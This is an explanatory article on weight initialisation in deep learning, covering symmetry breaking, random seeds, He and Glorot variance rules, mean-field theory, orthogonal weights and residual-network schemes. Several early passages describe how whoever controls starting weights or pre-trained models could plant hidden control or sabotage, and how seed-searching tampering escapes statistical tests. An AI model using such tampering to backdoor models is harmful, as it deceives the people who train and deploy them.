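# Weight initialisation in deep learning: its effect on training and generalisation, and the security consequences

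## What initialisation is and why networks need it

Weight initialisation is the step that sets a neural network's weights before training begins. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and a large network has billions of them. Training changes them in small steps from their starting values, which a computer usually draws at random. Those starting values affect whether training works at all, what the network learns, and how much two networks trained the same way differ. They also matter for security, because anyone who can set them can influence the finished model without altering its training data.

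### Layers, loss and descent

A basic network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a bias (another adjustable number), and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed non-linear curve. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The units between the input and output are called hidden units. A unit's fan-in is the number of inputs it receives from the previous layer.

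Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Backpropagation works backwards from the output layer to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out backpropagation in the 1986 chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, where they pictured training as a descent on a surface in weight space whose height at each point is the error. Researchers now call this surface the loss landscape, and initialisation picks the point where the descent begins.

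The starting weights affect both trainability and generalisation. Trainability is whether gradient descent can reduce the training loss in practice. Generalisation is how well the trained network performs on data it was not trained on. A network can reach a training loss near zero and still generalise badly.

### Why equal starting weights fail

The simplest plan would be to give every weight the same value. A network with one input x, two hidden units and one output is enough to show why that fails. Call the weights into the hidden units w₁ and w₂, the weights out of them v₁ and v₂, and the activation function φ, and leave out the biases. The output is

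o = v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x)

and with a target y and the loss L = ½(o − y)², the gradients for hidden unit j are

∂L/∂vⱼ = (o − y) φ(wⱼx)

∂L/∂wⱼ = (o − y) vⱼ φ′(wⱼx) x

Nothing in these two formulas distinguishes one hidden unit from the other except its own two weights. If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, both units get the same gradients, take the same step, and are equal again at the next step, and so on for as long as training lasts. Take x = 1, y = 1, ReLU, and all four weights at 0.5. Each hidden unit outputs 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, and every gradient comes to −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, all four weights move to 0.525. The output has risen to about 0.55, so the loss has fallen, but the hidden units are still copies of each other. (Had all the weights started at zero, every gradient would have been zero and nothing would have moved.)

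If the incoming weights start at 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the gradients for v₁ and v₂ are −0.3 and −0.2. The small difference in starting weights is enough to make the outgoing weights differ after one step, and from the second step the incoming weights receive different gradients as well.

Hidden units that stay identical limit what a network can learn. One example is the exclusive-or problem, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Rumelhart and colleagues recalled that a network without hidden units cannot solve it, and they trained networks with two hidden units that could. If those two units stay identical, the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs and can move in only one direction as that sum increases, so the network cannot learn exclusive-or however long it trains. The same holds at any width, and a layer of 256 units that starts with constant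 weights behaves as a single unit. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes a check on a layer of 16 hidden units. The largest difference between the gradients of any unit and those of the first is 0.00 with constant weights, and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random weights, depending on the software library.

Rumelhart and colleagues' remedy was to start from "small random weights", which has been the standard approach ever since. Its effect is called symmetry breaking. Hidden units in a layer are interchangeable, because swapping two of them together with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Random initial weights make the units differ from one another. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the initialisation determines which unit in such a layer comes to implement which feature. Two training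 runs can therefore learn much the same features but store them in different units.

Training needs something to break the symmetry. The starting weights usually do this, but other sources of variation can too. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built an image classifier, ConstNet, in which almost all the weights start at zero. Information still gets through because skip connections carry a signal past a layer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ConstNet reached 95.37% accuracy, against 95.40% for the same network with a conventional random start. Rounding differences in the hardware had broken the symmetry. A graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and because each addition is rounded, the order slightly changes the sum. When Blumenfeld and colleagues made the computation deterministic,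 accuracy fell to 24.79%.

This is good evidence that the all-equal state is unstable, as Rumelhart and colleagues had argued, and that very little noise is enough to move a network out of it. It is weaker evidence that people should stop initialising weights randomly. The networks started from zero were a few epochs (passes through the training data) behind the randomly started ones and failed at high learning rates where the latter still trained. On some hardware, they also stayed at 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, for an unpredictable time before they began to learn.

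### From a seed to a set of weights

Computers can collect true randomness from physical processes such as thermal noise, but too slowly for most uses, so machine learning software uses a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG). This is a deterministic algorithm that turns one number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) describe the steps that follow in *One RNG to Rule Them All*.

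The generator (common ones are Mersenne Twister, Philox and ThreeFry) emits whole numbers, usually of 32 or 64 bits. Dividing a 64-bit number u by 2⁶⁴ gives a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and stretching and shifting that value gives a uniform draw from any interval. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution one more step is necessary. The Box–Muller transform takes two uniform values u₀ and u₁ and returns two independent normal ones:

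z₀ = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁)

z₁ = √(−2 ln u₀) · sin(2πu₁)

Multiplying z₀ and z₁ by the desired standard deviation σ gives two weights. Suppose u₀ is 0.5 and u₁ is 1/12. Then z₀ is about 1.02 and z₁ is about 0.59. In a layer with σ = 0.1, the first two weights are therefore about 0.102 and 0.059. The software repeats this until it has filled every layer.

Because each step is deterministic, anyone who knows the seed can compute the whole stream of numbers, but the seed alone does not determine the weights. *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the deep learning library PyTorch, warns that results may differ between library releases, and between an ordinary processor (CPU) and a GPU, even with identical seeds. A user's post on the library's forum, *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, reports that with seed 10 the CPU always returned −0.6014, −1.0122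 and −0.3023 as its first three normally distributed values, while the GPU always returned −0.1029, 1.6810 and −0.2708. Recreating a set of starting weights therefore requires the seed, the generator, the software version, the device, and the order in which the program requested its numbers.

### The distribution and the draw

Initialisation therefore has two steps. The designer chooses a distribution, which sets how large the weights typically are and whether they have some structure, such as zeros in certain layers. The seed then determines a particular draw from that distribution. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the distribution as defining an ensemble of networks, and the designer's job as choosing a distribution whose ensemble behaves well on the task. Theorists can calculate the ensemble's average behaviour, which for wide networks describes nearly every member.

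Practitioners give the draw much less thought than the distribution. The sample code in PyTorch's documentation uses 0 as the seed, and any other number would do as well. Whether the choice of draw matters is an empirical question, and evidence about the distribution cannot settle it, because individual draws from an excellent distribution can still lead to models that disagree with one another. The distinction also matters for security, since a badly chosen distribution is visible in the source code and in the overall spread of the weights, whereas one draw from a good distribution looks much like any other.

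### Other sources of randomness

Training runs can differ in more than their starting weights. Software shuffles the training data and feeds it to the network in small batches, so the order of examples changes. Data augmentation randomly alters each image, for instance by cropping or flipping it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. In its review of earlier work, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) groups these with random initialisation as algorithmic sources of variation, separate from those in hardware and low-level software.

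The hardware effects look negligible for a single operation. In a test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), non-deterministic execution of one operation changed its output by 0.003%. But no seed controls this variation. A user can only turn it off where the library allows, which usually slows execution. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured churn, the disagreement between the predictions of separately trained copies of a model, over five runs. Fixing the data order alone did not seem to reduce churn, but fixing both the data order and the starting weights did. With all algorithmic randomness removed, runs on a CPU agreed exactly, while hardware non-determinism still caused disagreement on other platforms.

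One seed commonly sets the starting weights, the data order and the dropout together, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, so two runs with different seeds differ in all three. To measure the effect of initialisation alone, an experimenter must vary the starting weights and keep the data order and dropout fixed.

### From random starts to pre-trained ones

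Small random weights worked well for shallow networks but poorly for deep ones. Glorot and Bengio wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010) that nobody appears to have trained deep multi-layer networks successfully before 2006. This began to change when Hinton, Osindero and Teh chose the starting point differently in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). They trained a network one layer at a time, without labels, and used the result to initialise a slower procedure. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* later studied this strategy in detail, and it came to be known as layer-wise pre-training.

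Glorot and Bengio called such pre-training "a particular form of initialization" and investigated why ordinary random initialisation worked poorly. They tracked activations and gradients during training in networks of one to five hidden layers, each with a thousand units. They attributed part of the problem to the logistic sigmoid, then a common activation function, and part to the scale of the random weights, which made gradients shrink as they passed back through the layers. They proposed a rule that sets the variance of the weights according to the sizes of the adjoining layers. A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that ReLU networks could reach their best performance without unsupervised pre-training, given a large labelled dataset. Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the variance rule to ReLU in 2015. Layer-wise pre-training fell out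 of use as a way to make deep networks trainable, since this could now be done with a line of code that set the scale of the initial weights.

Pre-training now has a broader meaning, usually training a large model on a broad body of data. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set for a particular purpose, starting from the pre-trained weights. Whoever trained the original model drew its random starting weights before pre-training, and the person fine-tuning it often downloads the pre-trained weights from a stranger.

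The person who runs the training nominally controls the starting weights. In practice, so do the developers of the library that contains the generator, anyone who can tamper with that library before it reaches the user, and the publisher of any pre-trained model. They could use this control to sabotage the network, obtain private data or gain a hidden means of control. Prabhu and colleagues point out that an attack on weight initialisation requires limited knowledge of the network's architecture and none of the training data.

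Tampering with the starting weights can be hard to detect. Statistical tests that compare the weights with their supposed distribution would catch weights of the wrong scale, but a test that checks only the overall spread of values would miss the same values in a different order. It would also miss an attacker who tried a million seeds and kept the one that best suited them, because those weights are a genuine output of the random number generator. Training overwrites the starting weights, so they can be tested later only if someone saved them or everything needed to regenerate them.

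## How the scale of random weights controls signals and gradients

When designers choose a distribution for the starting weights, they mainly set its scale. A signal passes through a new set of random weights at every layer, so a small error in scale compounds. If each layer doubles the signal's variance, 30 layers multiply it by about a billion, and halving it at each layer shrinks it by the same factor. Gradients grow or shrink in the same way as they pass backward through the network. Researchers first worked out the weight variance that avoids this, and later studied what other properties the starting weights of a very deep network need.

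### The variance rule for ReLU layers

Take one unit with fan-in n and a bias of zero. Before the activation function, its value is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero. The terms of the sum are then uncorrelated, their variances add up, and

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E(x²)

where E(x²) is the average squared input. This is larger than the variance of x, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so do not average to zero.

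Each input is itself the ReLU of some value y′ in the previous layer. With symmetric random weights, y′ is as likely to be positive as negative. ReLU sets the negative half to zero and leaves the positive half alone, so E(x²) is half the variance of y′. Putting this into the formula gives

Var(y) = (n · Var(w) / 2) · Var(y′)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived this factor and set it to 1. The result is the He rule (software libraries often call it Kaiming initialisation):

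Var(w) = 2/n

A layer with a fan-in of 512 should therefore start with weights whose standard deviation is √(2/512), or 0.0625. The rule also covers convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels has a fan-in of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576. For activation functions that multiply negative inputs by a slope a instead of zeroing them, the variance becomes 2/((1 + a²)n).

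Gradients lead to a similar condition. The gradient at a unit's output is a weighted sum of the gradients at the m units it feeds in the next layer, where m is the unit's fan-out. ReLU has slope 1 for half of those units and slope 0 for the rest, so each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by m · Var(w)/2. Keeping gradients steady requires a weight variance of 2/m, which differs from 2/n whenever neighbouring layers differ in width.

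For ReLU networks the conflict is mild. If every layer sets its weight variance to 2/m, each layer multiplies the variance of the forward signal by n/m, its fan-in divided by its fan-out. One layer's fan-out is the next layer's fan-in, so the intermediate widths cancel in the product. A network that widens from 64 to 512 channels therefore ends up with an eighth of the signal variance, regardless of its depth. He et al. concluded that either condition is sufficient alone, and all the models in their paper trained with either.

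### The Glorot compromise

Glorot and Bengio had derived their rule five years earlier. They assumed an activation function that is close to a straight line of slope 1 around zero, as tanh is. Nothing is then cut off, the factor of one half disappears, and the two conditions are

n · Var(w) = 1 (signals)

m · Var(w) = 1 (gradients)

Both can hold only if n = m. Glorot and Bengio averaged them, which gives (n + m)/2 · Var(w) = 1, or

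Var(w) = 2/(n + m)

The Glorot rule, also called Xavier initialisation, sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Glorot and Bengio drew the weights from a uniform distribution between −a and a, which has variance a²/3, so a = √(6/(n + m)).

In a layer with 400 inputs and 100 outputs, a weight variance of 0.0025 keeps the variance of the signal constant, while 0.01 keeps the variance of the gradient constant. Either choice changes the other variance by a factor of four. The Glorot rule sets the weight variance to 0.004, which multiplies the signal variance by 1.6 and the gradient variance by 0.4.

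### Thirty layers

If the weights in a ReLU network have variance 1/fan-in, which is the Glorot rule for layers of equal width, each layer halves the variance of the signal. Over 30 layers, the variance falls by a factor of 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. The typical size of the signal is the square root of the variance, so it falls by a factor of 2¹⁵, about 33,000.

Gradients shrink as much as the signal does. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal entering it and the gradient coming back to it. The layers before the weight shrink the signal, and the layers after it shrink the returning gradient, so every weight in the network receives a gradient tens of thousands of times smaller than it would under the He rule.

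Kaiming He and colleagues ran this comparison on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their 30-layer network had 27 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The network trained with their rule, but with the Glorot rule the gradients vanished and learning stalled completely, even with more epochs.

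The difference was much smaller in shallower networks. A 22-layer network trained under both rules, although its error began to fall later with the Glorot rule. By the same calculation, the signal in that network shrank by a factor of about 2,000 under the Glorot rule. The calculation gives the shrinkage correctly but not the threshold at which it stops training. Results from this network and the deeper one suggest that, for this training procedure, the threshold lay between 2,000 and 33,000. At 14 layers, the choice of rule made no clear difference to accuracy: the network's first guess was wrong on 33.82% of images with the He rule and 33.90% with the Glorot rule.

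Once it trained, the 30-layer network misclassified 38.56% of images, clearly more than the 14-layer network did. Kaiming He and colleagues had made such deep models trainable, but they acknowledged that they had not yet seen a benefit from training them.

Their formula also explains why others had trouble training deep networks. Designers at the time often used a standard deviation of 0.01 for the initial weights in every layer. Deep models in VGG, a well-known family of image classifiers, were hard to train this way, so the designers had to train a shallower network first and use its weights to initialise the deeper one. For a VGG model with ten convolutional layers, the formula gives standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059, depending on the number of filters. Using 0.01 throughout makes the gradient that reaches the second convolutional layer about 17,000 times too small.

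However, a shrunken signal does not always stop training. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small ReLU network with four layers of weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 25 starting scales, using the same standard deviation in every layer. Training was smooth between about 0.01 and 0.1, failed below roughly 0.001 and became unstable above 1. The network learned at 0.01, even though the variance formula predicts that its signal's variance shrinks more than a billionfold at that scale, as much as in the 30-layer example. This is probably because Han used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients do not necessarily produce small steps. A four-layer network also has fewer weights to correct than a 30-layer one. This is one preprint on a very small network, but it suggests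 that the variance factor alone is not enough to judge whether a network can be trained.

### Two inputs instead of one

A network can keep the size of its signals constant and still be impossible to train if its last layer produces almost the same values for different inputs, such as a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry. Mean-field theory predicts whether pairs of inputs stay distinguishable as they pass through a network with random weights.

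Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, developed it for very wide layers. A unit in such a layer adds up many independent random terms, so the values across the layer follow a normal distribution, and one number, the variance, describes them. Write the variance of each weight as σ_w²/n, so that σ_w² measures the scale of the weights independently of the layer's width, and let σ_b² be the variance of the biases. The variance q of the values before the activation function φ then changes from layer to layer as

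q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E averages over it. For ReLU the average is q/2, and with zero biases the recursion reduces to the calculation behind the He rule.

Tanh behaves differently because it flattens out and limits large signals. If the biases are zero and σ_w is below 1, every signal shrinks towards zero. If σ_w is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until q settles at a fixed value q*. Poole and colleagues found that q often reaches q* in only four layers.

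Now send in two inputs, and let c be the correlation between their values in a layer. It is 1 when the two patterns are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Once q has settled,

c_l = (σ_w² · E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_{l−1}. A correlation of 1 always stays at 1, since identical inputs give identical outputs. What matters is whether two inputs that are almost identical drift together or apart, and this depends on the slope of the recursion at c = 1:

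χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

This quantity, χ (chi), is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small difference between inputs.

If χ is below 1, differences between inputs disappear and all inputs end up with a correlation of 1. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. It hinders learning because inputs with different labels become indistinguishable. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where differences grow and every pair of inputs approaches the same correlation below 1, however similar the two were at the start. Two nearly identical photographs then come out no more alike than any other pair, so what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

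Poole and colleagues found that the recursions closely matched simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. Correlations took about 20 layers to settle, while variances took four. They also passed a circle of inputs through random networks. In the ordered phase, the circle contracted towards a point, and in the chaotic phase it became increasingly tangled.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that χ also governs gradients. In a network of constant width, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by χ during backpropagation, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. A critical initialisation puts the network on the line χ = 1, which separates the two phases. For ReLU, the slope φ′ is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the critical value is σ_w² = 2, the same as in the He rule.

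### How deep a signal can travel

In the ordered phase, the gap between the correlation and its final value of 1 shrinks by a factor of about χ per layer. After l layers it has shrunk by χˡ, which equals e^(−l/ξ) with

ξ = 1/(−ln χ)

Schoenholz and colleagues call ξ a depth scale, meaning the number of layers over which the difference between two inputs falls to about 37% of its starting value.

With χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. With χ = 0.99 it is about 99.5. After 30 layers, a network with χ = 0.9 has kept 4% of the original gap, and a network with χ = 0.99 has kept 74%. As χ approaches 1 the depth scale grows without limit. (In the chaotic phase a similar formula holds, with the slope taken at the correlation where pairs settle instead of at 1.)

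The depth scale ξ describes untrained networks, but Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesised that it also limits trainable depth, because a network can be trained only if information can pass through it. They tested this by training fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that on both datasets networks trained successfully when their depth was not much larger than ξ. This explains why one choice of variances works at ten layers and fails at a hundred, but it doesn't predict the exact layer at which training breaks down. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) claims a more precise description of the maximum trainable depth for networks with dropout, which suggests that the original formula could be improved for those networks.

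A sufficiently shallow network can also train well when it is initialised away from the critical line. With χ = 0.9, for example, the depth scale is about ten layers. The theory supports critical initialisation for deep plain networks but does not show that shallow ones need it.

Dropout makes even two identical inputs differ after one layer, because it switches off different units for each input. Suppose each unit stays on with probability ρ and the network rescales the remaining signals to keep their mean. For a ReLU network, the weight variance that preserves the size of the signal drops from 2/n to 2ρ/n, and one layer then turns a correlation of 1 into a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 1 is therefore not a fixed point for any ρ below 1. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that this removes the sharp boundary between order and chaos, so the depth scale is always finite.

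They conclude that dropout strongly limits the depth at which a network can train. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) examines the same limit in ReLU networks and describes 100 layers as too deep for training with dropout. Choosing the weight variance that keeps the signal's size steady does not remove the limit, because dropout still disturbs the correlations.

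### Dynamical isometry and orthogonal weights

χ is an average over directions, and averages can hide a lot. The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small changes in different directions. Imagine a Jacobian that stretches half of all directions by 1.41 and flattens the other half to zero. Its average squared stretch is 1, which satisfies the variance rules, but half of the directions in the gradient are gone.

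Dynamical isometry is the stronger requirement that all singular values of the input–output Jacobian lie near 1. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) credits the argument for this requirement to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who studied deep linear networks in 2013, and to Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, who brought in random matrix theory in 2017.

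Independent normal weights do not keep all the Jacobian's singular values close to 1. In a linear network, which has no activation function, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices. If these matrices are square and their weights have the correct variance, the average squared singular value stays at 1, but the relative variance of the squared values (their variance divided by the square of their mean) grows by 1 with every layer. After 30 layers, their standard deviation is about 5.5 times their mean. A few directions then dominate the gradient, and its components in most other directions are close to zero.

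Orthogonal initialisation avoids this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1, and any product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. To generate a random one, the software fills a square matrix with values drawn from a normal distribution, then uses QR decomposition to split it into an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one. It keeps the orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by σ_w to set the scale. The weights are still random and depend on the seed, but those within a layer are no longer independent of each other.

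In a linear network, orthogonal weights give exact dynamical isometry at any depth, but activation functions make this harder to achieve. Inactive units in a ReLU layer pass no signal, so with layers of equal width about half of the layer's singular values are zero whatever the weights. The slope of tanh is close to 1 only while signals are small.

*Dynamical isometry and a mean field theory of CNNs* (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of what this line of work made possible. It shows how to train 10,000-layer "vanilla" convolutional networks, which lack the skip connections and normalisation layers that most deep networks rely on. This result about trainability does not establish that a plain network benefits from so many layers, and the 30-layer network of He and colleagues suggests that it may not.

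### Is the critical point the best place to start?

Combette and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument for critical initialisation, but also narrow its scope. They study fully connected networks with smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, and let the width go to infinity before the depth.

On most of the critical line, correlations between inputs still converge to 1, but slowly, as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. At infinite depth, the inputs can no longer be told apart. The only exception is one point on the line, which for tanh and sine is σ_w = 1 with no biases. There, the final correlation between two inputs still depends on how similar they were at the start.

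Below the critical point, with no biases and σ_w less than 1, the signal shrinks exponentially with depth. Correlations should also survive here in theory, but in a simulation they collapsed after a few dozen layers, when the numbers became too small for the computer to represent accurately. At the critical point, the variance falls only in proportion to 1/depth. Even there, information about the inputs is lost if the activation function's second derivative at zero is nonzero. Combette and colleagues show this by adding half of sin² to a sine activation, which makes correlations collapse layer by layer.

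Their calculation also counts against dynamical isometry, because at the critical point the average squared singular value of the whole network's Jacobian decays as 1/depth, whether the weights are orthogonal or normally distributed. Pennington and colleagues had assumed that signals settle quickly, so they treated the slopes of the activation function as constant from layer to layer. But signals settle slowly at the critical point, and the small departures of the slopes from 1 add up.

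How much this matters depends on the size of the input. To leading order, Combette and colleagues' recursion implies an average squared stretch of

1/(1 + A · q₀ · L)

after L layers, where q₀ is the variance of the signal at the start and A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. With a sine activation and q₀ = 1, a hundred layers reduce it to about 0.01. With q₀ = 0.001 it is still 0.91. So a network of finite depth can stay close to dynamical isometry if its signals are small. The cost is that small signals meet only the straight part of the activation function, and the network starts out nearly linear. Combette and colleagues note that a purely linear network preserves correlations perfectly but cannot build structure that the input lacks. They leave this trade-off to future work.

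They do not regard the loss of isometry as an obstacle to learning. In a very wide network, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel determines how quickly gradient descent learns each aspect of the data. They prove that this matrix is proportional to the matrix of output correlations at the critical point and at great depth, with the decay of the Jacobian cancelling out. The benefit of orthogonal weights is a less noisy kernel in networks of realistic width.

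This makes a good case for the critical point in very deep, plain networks with tanh-like activations, but does not establish that it is the best starting point in general. The analysis excludes ReLU, which is unbounded, and does not cover convolutional networks, skip connections or transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The experiments measure correlations, Jacobians and kernels at initialisation. For benefits in training, Combette and colleagues cite their earlier paper, which reported better results on a range of tasks when sine networks started at the critical point.

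Common practice does not follow the theory closely. Combette and colleagues place the usual starting weights for sine networks in the chaotic phase, and PyTorch's default for the same networks, which has σ_w² = 1/3, in the ordered phase. The slope of a sine or tanh never exceeds 1, so under PyTorch's default χ is at most 1/3 and the depth scale is less than one layer.

### Finite width and the steps after the first

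The mean-field recursions are exact only for infinitely wide layers, where every draw of weights from the same distribution produces the same signal variances and correlations. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so each draw departs slightly from the prediction.

With independent normal weights, these departures build up with depth. Combette and colleagues estimate that, at the critical point, the relative error in a correlation after L layers of width N is proportional to √(L/N). For 30 layers, that expression is about 0.09 at a width of 4,096 and about 0.7 at a width of 64, where the theory predicts the behaviour of any single network poorly. With orthogonal weights, the error is proportional to 1/√N and does not grow with depth. In their simulations of a sine network 512 units wide, correlations followed something like a random walk from layer to layer under normal weights,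 although their average matched the theory. The correlations barely changed under orthogonal weights. Different random seeds can therefore produce noticeably different signal propagation in a deep, narrow network, even when the variance is ideal.

The derivations above also leave out training. They all assume that the weights are independent of the signals passing through them. Schoenholz and colleagues had to assume further that the weights carrying gradients back are independent of those carrying signals forward, although they are the same weights. Such assumptions can be reasonable for freshly drawn random weights, but the first gradient step changes the weights in response to the data, and from then on the independence no longer holds exactly.

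The effect of the starting scale on test accuracy depends heavily on the training procedure. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) at a low learning rate, average test accuracy in a nine-layer network differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst scales, although every scale reached at least 99.5% training accuracy. With Adam and two related optimisers, the gap was between 4.0 and 4.7 points. With a well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent, it disappeared. In networks of 56 and 110 layers, large starting scales increasingly impaired training itself, even though these networks contained normalisation layers that rescale the signal.

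## Initialisation in residual networks and transformers

The variance rules described so far suit plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. Most deep networks now contain skip connections as well, and there the He rule makes signals explode. A residual block with a skip connection computes

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

where the residual branch F_l usually contains two or three layers. Under the He rule, the output of the branch has the same variance as its input. The branch's random weights have mean zero, so its output is uncorrelated with x_l, and the two variances add up. Every block therefore doubles the variance, which grows exponentially with depth.

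Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, proved that gradients explode too. When the signal is huge at the last layer, an untrained classifier makes extremely confident guesses, most of them wrong, and the loss is very large. For ReLU networks without normalisation, they showed that the gradient at the input x of any block is at least

(loss − H) / ‖x‖

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. In the early blocks x is still small, so a large loss forces a large gradient there.

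### Scaling the branches down

Dividing the output of every block by √2 keeps the variance constant, but this is not enough. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) trained image classifiers of three depths on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. In the table, d is the number of residual blocks, and "failed" means that accuracy stayed at its starting level at every learning rate.

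| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, branches at full strength | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, each block divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| No normalisation, branches start at 1/√d strength | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalisation, branches start at zero | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

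With division by √2, the branch and the skip connection contribute equally to each block's output. Each block therefore replaces half of the variance from the skip path with the output of a random branch, so after 30 blocks less than a billionth of the variance comes directly from the input. The signal is the right size, but almost all of it has passed through a long series of random transformations.

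Multiplying each of N branches by 1/√N works much better. Each block then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/N, so all N blocks together multiply it by less than e (about 2.72). De and Smith point out that scaling a branch down also shrinks the gradient through it by the same factor, which keeps gradients in a reasonable range.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2, presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), applies this factor to the initial weights at the end of each branch. A 12-layer GPT-2 model has 24 branches, two per layer, so if its other weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, these start at 0.02/√24, or about 0.004. GPT-2 also normalises the input of each branch, so even without the factor, the variance of its activations would grow only linearly with depth. With the factor, all the branches together add about as much variance as one unscaled branch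 would.

### Starting the branches at zero

A branch can also start by contributing nothing. De and Smith's method, SkipInit, puts one trainable multiplier α at the end of each branch and sets it to zero before training. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, arrived at nearly the same design and applied it to transformers:

x_{l+1} = x_l + α_l F_l(x_l), with α_l = 0 at the start

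The untrained stack of blocks passes its input through unchanged, so it has exact dynamical isometry, even with ReLU. The weights inside a branch receive no gradient at first, because α, which scales the branch's output, starts at zero. α does receive a gradient, so the branch weights begin to learn after the first step. The hidden units inside the branch still differ from each other because their weights started at random values.

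Bachlechner and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on Wikipedia text until they reached a set level of prediction error. ReZero took 8,800 steps, and the original transformer took 13,690. With α starting at 1 instead of 0, the ReZero network took 14,506 steps, so most of the gain came from the starting value. At 64 layers, the original transformer and the version with α = 1 both diverged, while ReZero trained at 64 and 128 layers. The speed comparison used one fixed learning rate for all methods, and tuning the rate separately for each might have narrowed the gap.

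Zhang and colleagues based Fixup on how much one training step changes the network's output. The updates to each branch move the output in highly correlated directions, so the effects of L branches add up instead of partly cancelling. For a learning rate η, each branch should therefore change the output by about η/L.

To see what this requires, replace a branch of m layers by a product of m numbers, a₁a₂…a_m·x. The gradient for one of these numbers is proportional to the product of all the others and x. The step is proportional to that gradient, and its effect on the output is proportional to the gradient squared. An effect of η/L therefore needs the product of the others to be about 1/√L. Fixup does this in three steps:

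1. The last layer of each branch and the final classification layer start at zero.
2. The other layers in each branch start from a standard rule such as He's, multiplied by L^(−1/(2m−2)).
3. Each branch gets a trainable multiplier that starts at 1, and trainable biases that start at 0 go before its layers and activation functions.

The factor in the second step is 0.1 for 100 two-layer branches and about 0.32 for 100 three-layer branches. Zhang and colleagues found that this step alone was necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks, while the other two steps improved performance. After one epoch, Fixup matched batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 even at 10,000 layers. This is good evidence of how training starts at such depths, but little evidence of final accuracy.

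### What normalisation does to the branches

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch. Inside a residual branch, it keeps the branch's output variance at about 1, however large the signal on the skip path is. Each block then adds about 1 to the variance instead of doubling it, so the variance at block l is about l. The branch in block 99 supplies only about 1% of the variance of that block's output.

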